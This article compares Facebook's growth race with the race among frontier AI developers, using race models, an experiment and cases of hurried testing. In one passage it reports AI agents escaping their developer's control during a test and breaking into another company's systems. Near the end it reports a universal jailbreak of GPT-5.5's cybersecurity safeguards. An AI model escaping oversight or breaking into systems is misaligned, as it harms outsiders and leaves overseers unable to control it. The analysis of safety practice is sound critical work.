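# Parallels between platform growth races and frontier AI release races

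## What is being compared and what the comparison claims

In the 2000s and 2010s, social media companies such as Facebook competed to gain users faster than their rivals, and dealt with many of the harms of their products only after millions of people had started using them. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several writers have argued that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are doing the same. A growth race is a competition between platforms to gain users fastest, in the belief that the largest network will win. A release race is a competition between AI developers to release a more capable model before their rivals do. Critics accuse the companies in both races of releasing products before anyone understands their harms and relying on fixing the problems later.

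### Facebook and the growth race

Fortune (2012) found posters all over Facebook's campus with the slogans "Move fast and break things" and "Done is better than perfect". Gergely, who writes the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter about software companies, lists more slogans from a small book that Facebook put on employees' desks in 2012, including "The Foolish Wait" and "The Wright Brothers Did Not Have Pilot Licenses".

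Zuckerberg (2012) defended the motto to investors in *Facebook IPO*, a letter released when the company filed to sell shares to the public that February. He wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." Facebook released small changes quickly and learned from the results, using a testing system that could try out thousands of versions of the site at a time. That is a sensible way to make software as long as a bad version does little harm and engineers can withdraw it. He does not discuss in the letter features that work as their engineers intended and still hurt people.

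Andrew Bosworth, a long-serving Facebook executive known as Boz, later defended the motto in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*. He compared the company to a hiker who climbs the nearest hill, sees higher mountains and has to go down into a valley to reach them. Facebook was on such a hill when it served only college students, and opening the site to everyone meant risking the users it already had. On this reading, the company must be willing to break its own good product, while critics usually have other people's losses in mind. Both can be right about the same decision, since a company that gambles with a product also gambles with whatever its users have entrusted to it.

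On April 30, 2014, at a developer conference, Zuckerberg announced a new motto, "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). He said that fixing bugs "was slowing us down", the Associated Press (2014) reported. Facebook also guaranteed that the interfaces outside apps depended on would stay stable for two years and promised to fix major bugs within 48 hours, according to The Next Web (2014). Business Insider quoted him as saying that Facebook would keep moving forward even if it went "a little bit slower upfront".

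Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, read the change of motto as a matter of efficiency. The details mostly support her reading, since the main beneficiaries were developers whose apps had kept breaking. Users also got anonymous logins and finer control over the data that apps receive, introduced at the same event, and Hempel (2014), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s decade of love*, quoted Zuckerberg admitting that the old culture was "really focused on us". But Gergely dates the shift in Facebook's engineering culture to the early 2020s, and even in 2022 he found surprisingly little automated testing there. The new motto is weak evidence that Facebook had changed how it dealt with harms, as opposed to bugs.

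The commercial reason for the hurry was the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from ten members to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. Most of those pairs will never want to talk, so the formula exaggerates the gain, but a newcomer choosing between two similar networks still has good reason to pick the one their friends already use. A small early lead can therefore widen even if the product doesn't improve.

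Advertisers and app makers also go where the users are, which adds to the pull. Facebook's *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the prospectus for its share sale, put expanding the company's "global user community" at the top of its strategy, although Facebook already had 901 million monthly users. It also warned investors that other social networks had been popular early and had since lost users, "in some cases precipitously". Network effects also work in reverse, because each person who leaves makes the service worth less to those who stay. An early lead is therefore valuable but can be lost, so a company that believes in network effects has a reason to keep hurrying even when it is ahead.

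### Frontier models and the release race

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build such models in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or act as agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

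Commercial rivalry came to AI late. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a friendly gathering of AI experts in Puerto Rico. Anthony Aguirre, one of its officers, later told Brustein, "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another" (*AI is moving fast enough to break things. Sound familiar?*, Bloomberg Businessweek, spring 2023). OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019. By March 2023 the institute was calling for a pause in the most advanced research, saying that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race".

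A frontier model goes through several stages before public release. During training, the developer runs the model on large clusters of computers, testing and adjusting it until it performs well. During internal deployment, the company's staff use the model for their own work, which can include building the next model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then describing their most powerful coding models as building themselves, a loose description, since people still direct the work.

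In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen customers, partners or researchers. A general release opens the model to anyone, usually through an app or a paid interface that other companies' software can use. Some developers instead publish the model's underlying files, which they cannot later withdraw. A limited release can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who had agreed to certain terms, and about a week later, Brustein wrote, the files appeared for download on the message board 4chan.

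Social networks had no close equivalent to this sequence of stages, because a social network without users has little to test. In AI, these stages complicate any claim about how hastily a model was released. A company may have used a model internally for months or only days before its public release, and outsiders can't tell which from the launch date alone. A developer can also nominally win a release race by announcing a model that few people are allowed to use.

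### Who draws the parallel

Writers who compare the two industries do not all make the same complaint. Brustein conceded that AI is "far different from social media" but defended the comparison on the grounds that many of the people involved had been around for the earlier boom, and that lawmakers had begun to respond seriously to social media only when the services were deeply entrenched.

The psychologists De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, writing on ChatGPT's first anniversary in late 2023, challenged the assumption that a company can fix its mistakes quickly. One of their examples was an algorithm meant to help American judges decide on bail. Engineers kept revising it to reduce racial bias, without success, until a researcher found in 2019, 17 years after its introduction, that the problem was how judges overruled it. Another was a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that treated ethnic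 origin and nationality as risk factors, and whose full damage took years to emerge. Both cases are good evidence that repair can be slow, but neither involved a race between companies, so they cannot show that racing was the cause.

Dash (2026), a technology writer and entrepreneur, blamed habit. He argued that the old Facebook refrain is still "burned into people's heads", so they consider it acceptable to ship almost any product if it helps a company catch up. He was referring to xAI, whose chatbot Grok trailed its competitors in usage.

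Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, she compared OpenAI to Facebook, which she said had promised users control of their data and a vote on its policies, then let both promises weaken. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to respect the company's principles but feared that later ones would not. She blamed a business model that earns money from attention. Her argument differs from one about racing because a company without rivals could also break its promises for this reason, though the two arguments often appear together.

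### The argument in five premises

Put together, these complaints make an argument that one can test:

1. Rivals believe that the prize goes to whoever moves first.
2. They buy speed by cutting safety work.
3. The people who would stop a launch lack the authority to do it.
4. The harm falls on outsiders and shows late.
5. Law arrives after the product has become entrenched.

The conclusion is that AI developers are repeating the platform pattern. Each premise makes one claim about platforms and another about AI developers, and the comparison can fail if either is wrong. For example, Facebook may have behaved differently from how it is usually described. The second premise, about safety work, matters more than the others because without it they describe only a fast industry with slow regulators, which would fit many industries that aren't compared to Facebook.

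The premise about moving first concerns what executives believe, and that belief may be false. Their decisions are better evidence of it than their speeches. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bring forward some releases in response to an "impressive model" from DeepSeek. When a rival's launch changes a company's schedule, that is very direct evidence. Accusations by departing staff are weaker evidence because they usually describe other people's motives. If a developer kept to its own timetable after a competitor's launch, that would be evidence against the premise, especially if it had a comparable model ready.

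Faster releases do not by themselves show that a company traded safety work for speed. It may have more computers, or its models may now write much of its code. Showing such a trade requires evidence that the company tested a model for less time than an earlier one of similar risk, launched it before the tests were finished, or moved safety staff to other work, together with some sign that competition was the reason. If testing held steady or grew while launches came faster, that would be evidence against the claim. OpenAI told Brustein in 2023 that the latest version of its model had gone through six months of vetting before release. This counts in OpenAI's favour, though it is the company's own account and the length of a test is a poor guide to its quality. The claim that platforms traded safety for speed needs evidence too. The Associated Press recalled that Facebook's engineers would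 push out products that were "not always fully baked", but releasing unfinished software is not in itself evidence of neglecting safety.

Someone can hold a senior title and still have no power to hold back a product. Facebook's prospectus disclosed that Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes, and therefore the election of directors. For AI developers, the cases that show who holds this power are launches that went ahead despite a recorded objection and launches that someone other than the chief executive stopped. Axios reported in April 2026 that one company was keeping a new model from the public because it was so powerful. This shows that a developer can hold back a model, but not whether anyone could have forced the company to do so if its leaders had wanted to launch.

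The premise about harm has two parts, who is harmed and when the harm becomes visible, and a case can fit one without fitting the other. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. The victim was an outsider, as the comparison predicts. But the harm happened before a launch was at issue, during the kind of careful testing that is the usual remedy for shipping too early. It also came to light within weeks, although its full extent emerged only in late August. Harms that fall mainly on paying customers, or that a developer finds and repairs before they spread, would count against this premise.

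For the legal part of the comparison, a product is entrenched when its users or the businesses built on it could not leave without serious loss, or when a regulator could no longer order changes without widespread disruption. A large user base is not enough. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT by February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*, but people who can move to a rival's chatbot in an afternoon are not locked in. Binding rules in force before a product is entrenched would weaken the comparison. Warnings under existing law would weaken it less, because they impose no new obligations. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the US Federal Trade Commission reminded technology companies that it had sued businesses over harmful products, and within days an advocacy group asked it to halt OpenAI's work on its GPT-4 model. Officials were paying attention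 much earlier than they had with social media.

### The same conduct from different causes

Even if all five premises hold, two industries can behave alike for different reasons. Facebook hurried to add members partly because each one made the network more useful to the next. A person who asks a chatbot to improve a letter gains little from a neighbour using it too. Altman's decision of January 2025 was a response to a competitor's model that seemed about as good as the American ones and had cost far less to make. In both cases the public gets a product sooner, but only Facebook's reason depends on a network effect.

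The difference matters most when choosing a remedy. A law requiring social networks to exchange messages with one another would let people leave the largest network without losing touch with their friends, which would remove much of the reward for being largest. The same law would have almost no effect on a developer who fears that a rival's next model will be better. If Dash is right that the cause is habit, developers will rush even where coming first brings no lasting advantage, and changing the rewards may take a long time to affect their behavior.

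## Why a race gives competitors a reason to cut safety work

A company that skips a safety test saves time, and in a race that time may decide who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a short mathematical model that later studies of AI races still build on. The paper is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it says the model could also apply to other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

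Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.6 scores 0.9. It loses to a team with capability 1.3 and safety 0.3, which scores 1.0 and then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

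A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Financial incentives alone can create enmity between companies. Network effects leave little for the second-largest social network, so platforms had reason to care a lot about losing. A chatbot company has less reason to care if customers who leave can easily switch back.

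### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by *d*, both teams know this, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its average payoff would be about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*, so its average payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

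*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the rival to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. Lower levels can also be stable if the rival has already cut its own precautions, but teams that start from complete safety and gradually undercut each other stop at *d*/*e*.

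With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The rival would have to drop its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, and it gains nothing by doing so, because staying behind gives it a 0.5 chance of an outcome it values at 0.6, which is also worth 0.3. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without losing the lead. Halving the lead to 0.1 halves the leader's safety level in the first two cases.

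The enmity in this calculation is the rival's, so a leader that bears no ill will still has to take risks if the team behind it would gamble to get ahead. A company's sincere concern about safety therefore doesn't determine how it will behave in a race. The size of the lead also matters in the formula, which fits Altman's promise of earlier releases after DeepSeek seemed to have shrunk the American developers' lead.

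Enmity could be higher between governments than between companies. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival country seemed unacceptable.

### More rivals and more information

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and that gap tends to shrink as more teams join. Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed races where teams know only their own capability, and races where they don't know even their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

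| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance makes the race safer because a team that sees a rival just ahead knows that a small cut in safety would change the result, while a team that knows nothing can't tell. However, adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than each team knowing only its own, if both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

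A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the result about the number of competitors in a different way. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work).

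The result on information is less secure, because each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what others do, whereas real companies can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and finds that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. Knowing a rival's strength can therefore intensify a single contest but help competitors restrain each other over a long one. AI developers release models repeatedly, so the long contest is more relevant to them, but the last race to some decisive system might look more like a single contest.

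### How a prize and a shared danger produce speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets developers choose how fast to go but fixes safety research at 5% of their computing power. Speed is still dangerous because safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a faster developer has less of it when it reaches each level of capability. A company could therefore become less safe while keeping its safety budget steady, so a steady budget would be weaker evidence than it first appears against the premise that rivals speed up by cutting safety work.

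Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe over time. If one rule bound all developers and aimed at their joint profit, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, since delay costs them only the wait for their money. Three separate developers each require 8.3%, about 33 times as much, for two reasons:

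- Shared hazard adds 0.5 percentage points. When one developer speeds up, the extra danger threatens the future profits of all three, but that developer counts only the threat to its own.
- The prize adds 7.5 points. Arriving a month earlier improves a developer's chance of becoming the market leader at the others' expense. Under a common rule nobody gains a head start, so this reward disappears.

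In Gan's main example, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The common rule lengthens that period to 69 months and reduces the chance to 6%. If the developers stay separate but speed no longer affects who wins the prize, they take 55 months and the chance is 12%.

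If only one developer slows to the common rule's pace, the risk falls much less. Its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Extra safety spending also has a limited effect, because developers respond by racing faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%.

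These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then set how strongly the prize motivates them to match that figure. A reader who doubts the assumption therefore has no reason to accept that the prize motivates them that strongly.

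How much of the extra danger each cause explains also depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in danger between racing and the common rule, while removing it second, after the shared hazard has been removed, closes only 39%. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, those shares fall to 69% and 20%. The more robust finding is that the two causes strengthen each other, because a developer that ignores most of the danger it creates will take larger risks for the same prize.

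### A disaster that would also hit the winner

The harms of social media fell mostly on users and other people outside the companies, whereas an AI catastrophe would also ruin the developer that caused it. That risk to themselves can make AI developers more careful, as changing a payoff in the 2013 model shows. Suppose the winner keeps its full reward even if its product causes a disaster, and the disaster doesn't hurt the losing team either. A rival that minds losing at all would then drop its safety to zero if that would win the race, so the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its own safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to at most 0.2.

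Sharing the danger therefore makes the race safer in this example. But at an enmity of 1, where teams regard losing as a catastrophe, the leader's safety level was already 0.2, so the fear of disaster adds no protection. These teams behave much like companies whose harms fall on someone else.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two companies race also depends on the size of the danger. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, and once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of them, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, they can't sustain a race, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety or its rival catch up. The companies in this model hold back only to protect their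 own profits, not out of concern for the public.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that if a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect the decision to launch. Suppose either company's system would carry a 10% chance of disaster. A company that waits while its rival launches still faces that 10%, and has lost the prize as well. Tan also finds that a worse potential disaster widens the range of conditions in which companies launch at an expected loss. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says the results differ because players in that model can still choose whether to race, while his are already racing.

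The disagreement is about whether one company's restraint makes the world safer. Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Those assumptions fit a system that would give its owner lasting control over everyone else, but they fit today's chatbots poorly because a company that is second this year can still earn money and lead next year.

On balance, a danger that also threatens the developer encourages caution, but only to the extent that the people in charge believe the danger is real. An executive who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will race much as if it could harm only other people. Many AI harms are also far too small to ruin the company responsible. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did not ruin OpenAI.

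### Safety as a selling point

In all these models, safety takes time or money and wins no customers. But real buyers avoid products that leak their data or give them wrong answers, so a company can also win customers by being careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a version of this objection, arguing that fierce competition should encourage considerable safety investment for many types of accident, partly because making an AI system safer is often hard to separate from making it better.

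The same work gives a reason why the objection doesn't apply to every danger. It argues that AI developers neglect research into rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can reward safety only if they notice it and it protects them. A bank that buys an AI system will care whether the system reveals account details, but it has less reason to pay extra for a test of whether the system could help a stranger make a weapon.

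Facebook's change of motto in 2014 fits this distinction, since it mainly benefited app developers, who could see what broke and whose businesses depended on the platform. Competition can thus make a product safer for its buyers while leaving other people exposed, and the argument that it leads companies to cut safety work is strongest for harms that buyers don't bear.

### People playing the race for money

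People may not make the choices that are rational under a model's assumptions. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They paired the players as rival companies and asked each to choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

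In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose safely and 2 if both chose unsafely. If only one chose unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

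With the 90% maximum, two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 units each, against about 7 each for two who always chose the unsafe one. But a player who always chose the safe option against an always-unsafe rival could expect only about 5, so also choosing the unsafe option was slightly better. After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time on average in both the 90% and 60% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group.

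Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that players' general taste for risk would influence their choices. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest involved the rival's previous move. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafely, which would turn a 50% chance into 70%. The analysis they had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, found a weaker link that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

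The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen safely, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. That result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, the estimate suggested the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again.

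Strangers playing for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes may tell us little about companies. A company has directors and lawyers who can object, a reputation to lose and regulators to answer to, but it also has far more to gain from winning, so it isn't clear whether the game exaggerates or understates the pressure.

The design has two further weaknesses as a test of AI races. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have been more careful without one. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas the harms of social media or an AI catastrophe also fall on other people. The result is most useful for suggesting what to look for in real companies. If they behave like these players, a developer will shorten its testing soon after a rival appears to have done so, even if the developer is still ahead. Checking this requires the dates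 of actual tests and launches.

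## Launch timing and testing time under competition

Companies rarely admit that a rival made them hurry, so outsiders have to look for signs of it. Three signs would suggest that competition set a launch date:

- The company moved its launch to match or beat a rival's.
- It cut testing short to meet a date it had already chosen.
- It published the product's safety documents after the release, or never.

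Moving a launch date forward is the most direct sign of rivalry, but releasing a finished product earlier may not make it any less safe. Shortened testing bears more on safety, though a company can also rush for reasons unrelated to competition. Late documentation is the easiest sign to check, because anyone can compare its date with the release date, but it is the weakest evidence, since a developer may have tested a model thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. Any list of launches also makes the industry look hastier than it is, because it leaves out models that developers postponed or cancelled.

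### Facebook Live

Facebook took two months to prepare its live video service for its worldwide launch in April 2016. Near the end of a product meeting early that year, Zuckerberg decided to let more than a billion users broadcast live, and more than 100 employees dropped other projects to work on it around the clock, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook, Rushing Into Live Video, Wasn't Ready for Its Dark Side*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. The team previously had 12 people, according to Contently's *The Untold Story of Facebook Live* (2016).

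Competition helps explain the urgency, since Facebook was losing younger users to Snapchat, as the media newsletter Cynopsis noted. It explains the date less well, because Zuckerberg had already planned to announce a new video section at Facebook's conference that April. There is no sign that Facebook cut short a planned test, but it left itself little time to settle questions that software testing can't answer, such as when moderators should cut off a violent broadcast. Social networks did not usually publish safety documents with a new feature, so there was none for Facebook to publish late.

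By March 2017 the Journal had counted at least 50 acts of violence broadcast on Facebook Live, including murder, suicides and the beating of a mentally disabled teenager in Chicago. Fortune (2017) pointed out that the vast majority of broadcasts were harmless and that Facebook's size made usage very hard to track. The count therefore doesn't show what share of broadcasts were violent, and a service open to a billion people would probably have carried some violence however long its engineers had taken to build it. More preparation might have helped moderators remove it sooner.

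On May 3, 2017, about 13 months after the launch, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would hire 3,000 more people to review content. They would enlarge the existing team of 4,500 by two-thirds, according to the BBC's *Facebook hires 3,000 to review content*. The new reviewers were to handle anything that users reported, not only live video. *Facebook to hire 3,000 more content reviewers after spate of violent videos* (Cooney, 2017) reports that the announcement came just after critics attacked the company for failing to take down videos of a killing in Cleveland and of a man in Thailand murdering his baby daughter.

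Facebook Live is therefore a good example of shipping first and fixing later, but not of timing a launch to beat a rival's. A company can be careless without showing any of the three signs.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

Cases from before 2025 are historical, because AI developers have since changed their models and testing methods. These cases include Google's 2023 launch of its chatbot Bard in response to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, in the same week as Google's annual developer conference.

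GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, a set of published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Three people told the Washington Post that testers had to fit the work into one week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said that the company had "basically failed at the process."

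A member of OpenAI's testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he conceded that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to do so.

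In April he had agreed with the leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it also shows that the leaders were prepared to change the model rather than move the launch date.

The case is good evidence that OpenAI cut testing to fit a launch, but weaker evidence that it did so because of Google. Launching in the week of Google's conference suggests a contest for attention, although the Post reported only who chose the date, not why. OpenAI also did not publish the model's system card, which describes its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, until August, about three months after the launch.

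This doesn't mean GPT-4o was dangerous. The employees who complained had expected it to pass its tests, but were dismayed that the company treated its new rules as an afterthought. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time for testing in future.

### From six months to days

In April 2025, nine months after the Post's article, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers got six months for GPT-4, but some got less than a week for o3, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. One person still testing models called this "reckless", according to City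 AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the sources' claim that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The report is the clearest evidence so far that a developer shortened testing because of competition, although it rests on anonymous accounts and does not tie o3's launch to any particular rival's. Three months earlier, Altman had promised to bring forward releases after DeepSeek's success, which is better evidence that competition moved release dates. Together they are fairly consistent with the premise about cutting safety work, but neither proves it for any single model.

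The six months and the few days may not be directly comparable. The few days are how long some testers had with o3, and OpenAI's whole testing effort may have lasted longer. OpenAI could also reuse methods that it had to invent for GPT-4. It did publish a system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and its Safety Advisory Group had concluded that neither reached the company's "High" threshold of danger in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

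A more serious complaint was that OpenAI had not run certain tests. To learn how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can first train it further on specialized material, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. This takes money, custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had promised such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. More time would not have helped unless the company had used it for this work.

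### Late and missing system cards

During the same months, both OpenAI and Google released products before their safety documents were ready. OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research on February 2, 2025, before publishing the tool's safety report, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The report, called a system card, followed weeks later. In mid-April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one and indicated that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to a spokesperson quoted by AllSides (2025).

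That defense is partly persuasive. In 2023 the leading developers promised the White House a report on every major release more powerful than the current state of the art, and OpenAI argued that its o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. But GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming, and users had no system card to help them judge what that improvement meant for safety.

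Google could not easily make the same argument. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2, a spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page document on April 16, about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager", Fortune reported, while Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

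The first version did not mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on April 28 but did not name them, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was among those that had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after the public release.

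The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google first called the model experimental and then a preview, although anyone could use it. The lawmakers asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public has access to it. Their definition is reasonable, since a label doesn't change what people can do with a model. It is also workable, as OpenAI showed by publishing a system card for GPT-4.5 while calling that model a "research preview".

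Bankston inferred that the companies were releasing models too quickly "in their competitive rush to dominate the field". He may be right, but the evidence in these cases consists almost entirely of late or missing documents. It does not show that OpenAI or Google moved a launch to match a rival's, or how long either tested these products. The public lost the chance to judge the safety tests when the products came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro was out for three weeks with no report at all and for about three months without a detailed one.

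### The pace of releases in 2026

Releases have since become very frequent. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. NDTV put the number from the main American developers at 10 to 12 or more, including variants. These figures overstate the number of new frontier models because a developer may release several versions of one model at different sizes and prices. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, came out on October 7 and costs about 75% less to run than its predecessor, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. A cheaper model can win customers without being the most capable, so its release is as much a part of price competition as of the release race.

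A better measure of the race is how long the best model stays ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Of the later models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months.

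Short leads make it riskier to delay a launch. If a developer spent six months testing a leading model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it could expect the top place to change three or four times before the launch. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts less safety when the gap between the top two teams is small, and a seven-week gap is small by 2023 standards. However, the index ranks models, not companies, so a stay at the top also ends when a developer replaces its own leading model.

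A fast pace doesn't require short tests either. A developer that launches a model every two months can test each one for six months if it keeps three in testing at a time. That would take more staff and computers, and each model would be several months old at launch.

### The safeguards of GPT-5.5

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before an outside check of its safeguards was complete. The UK AI Security Institute rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from misusing those skills. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works across many kinds of request. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test and took experts six hours to develop.

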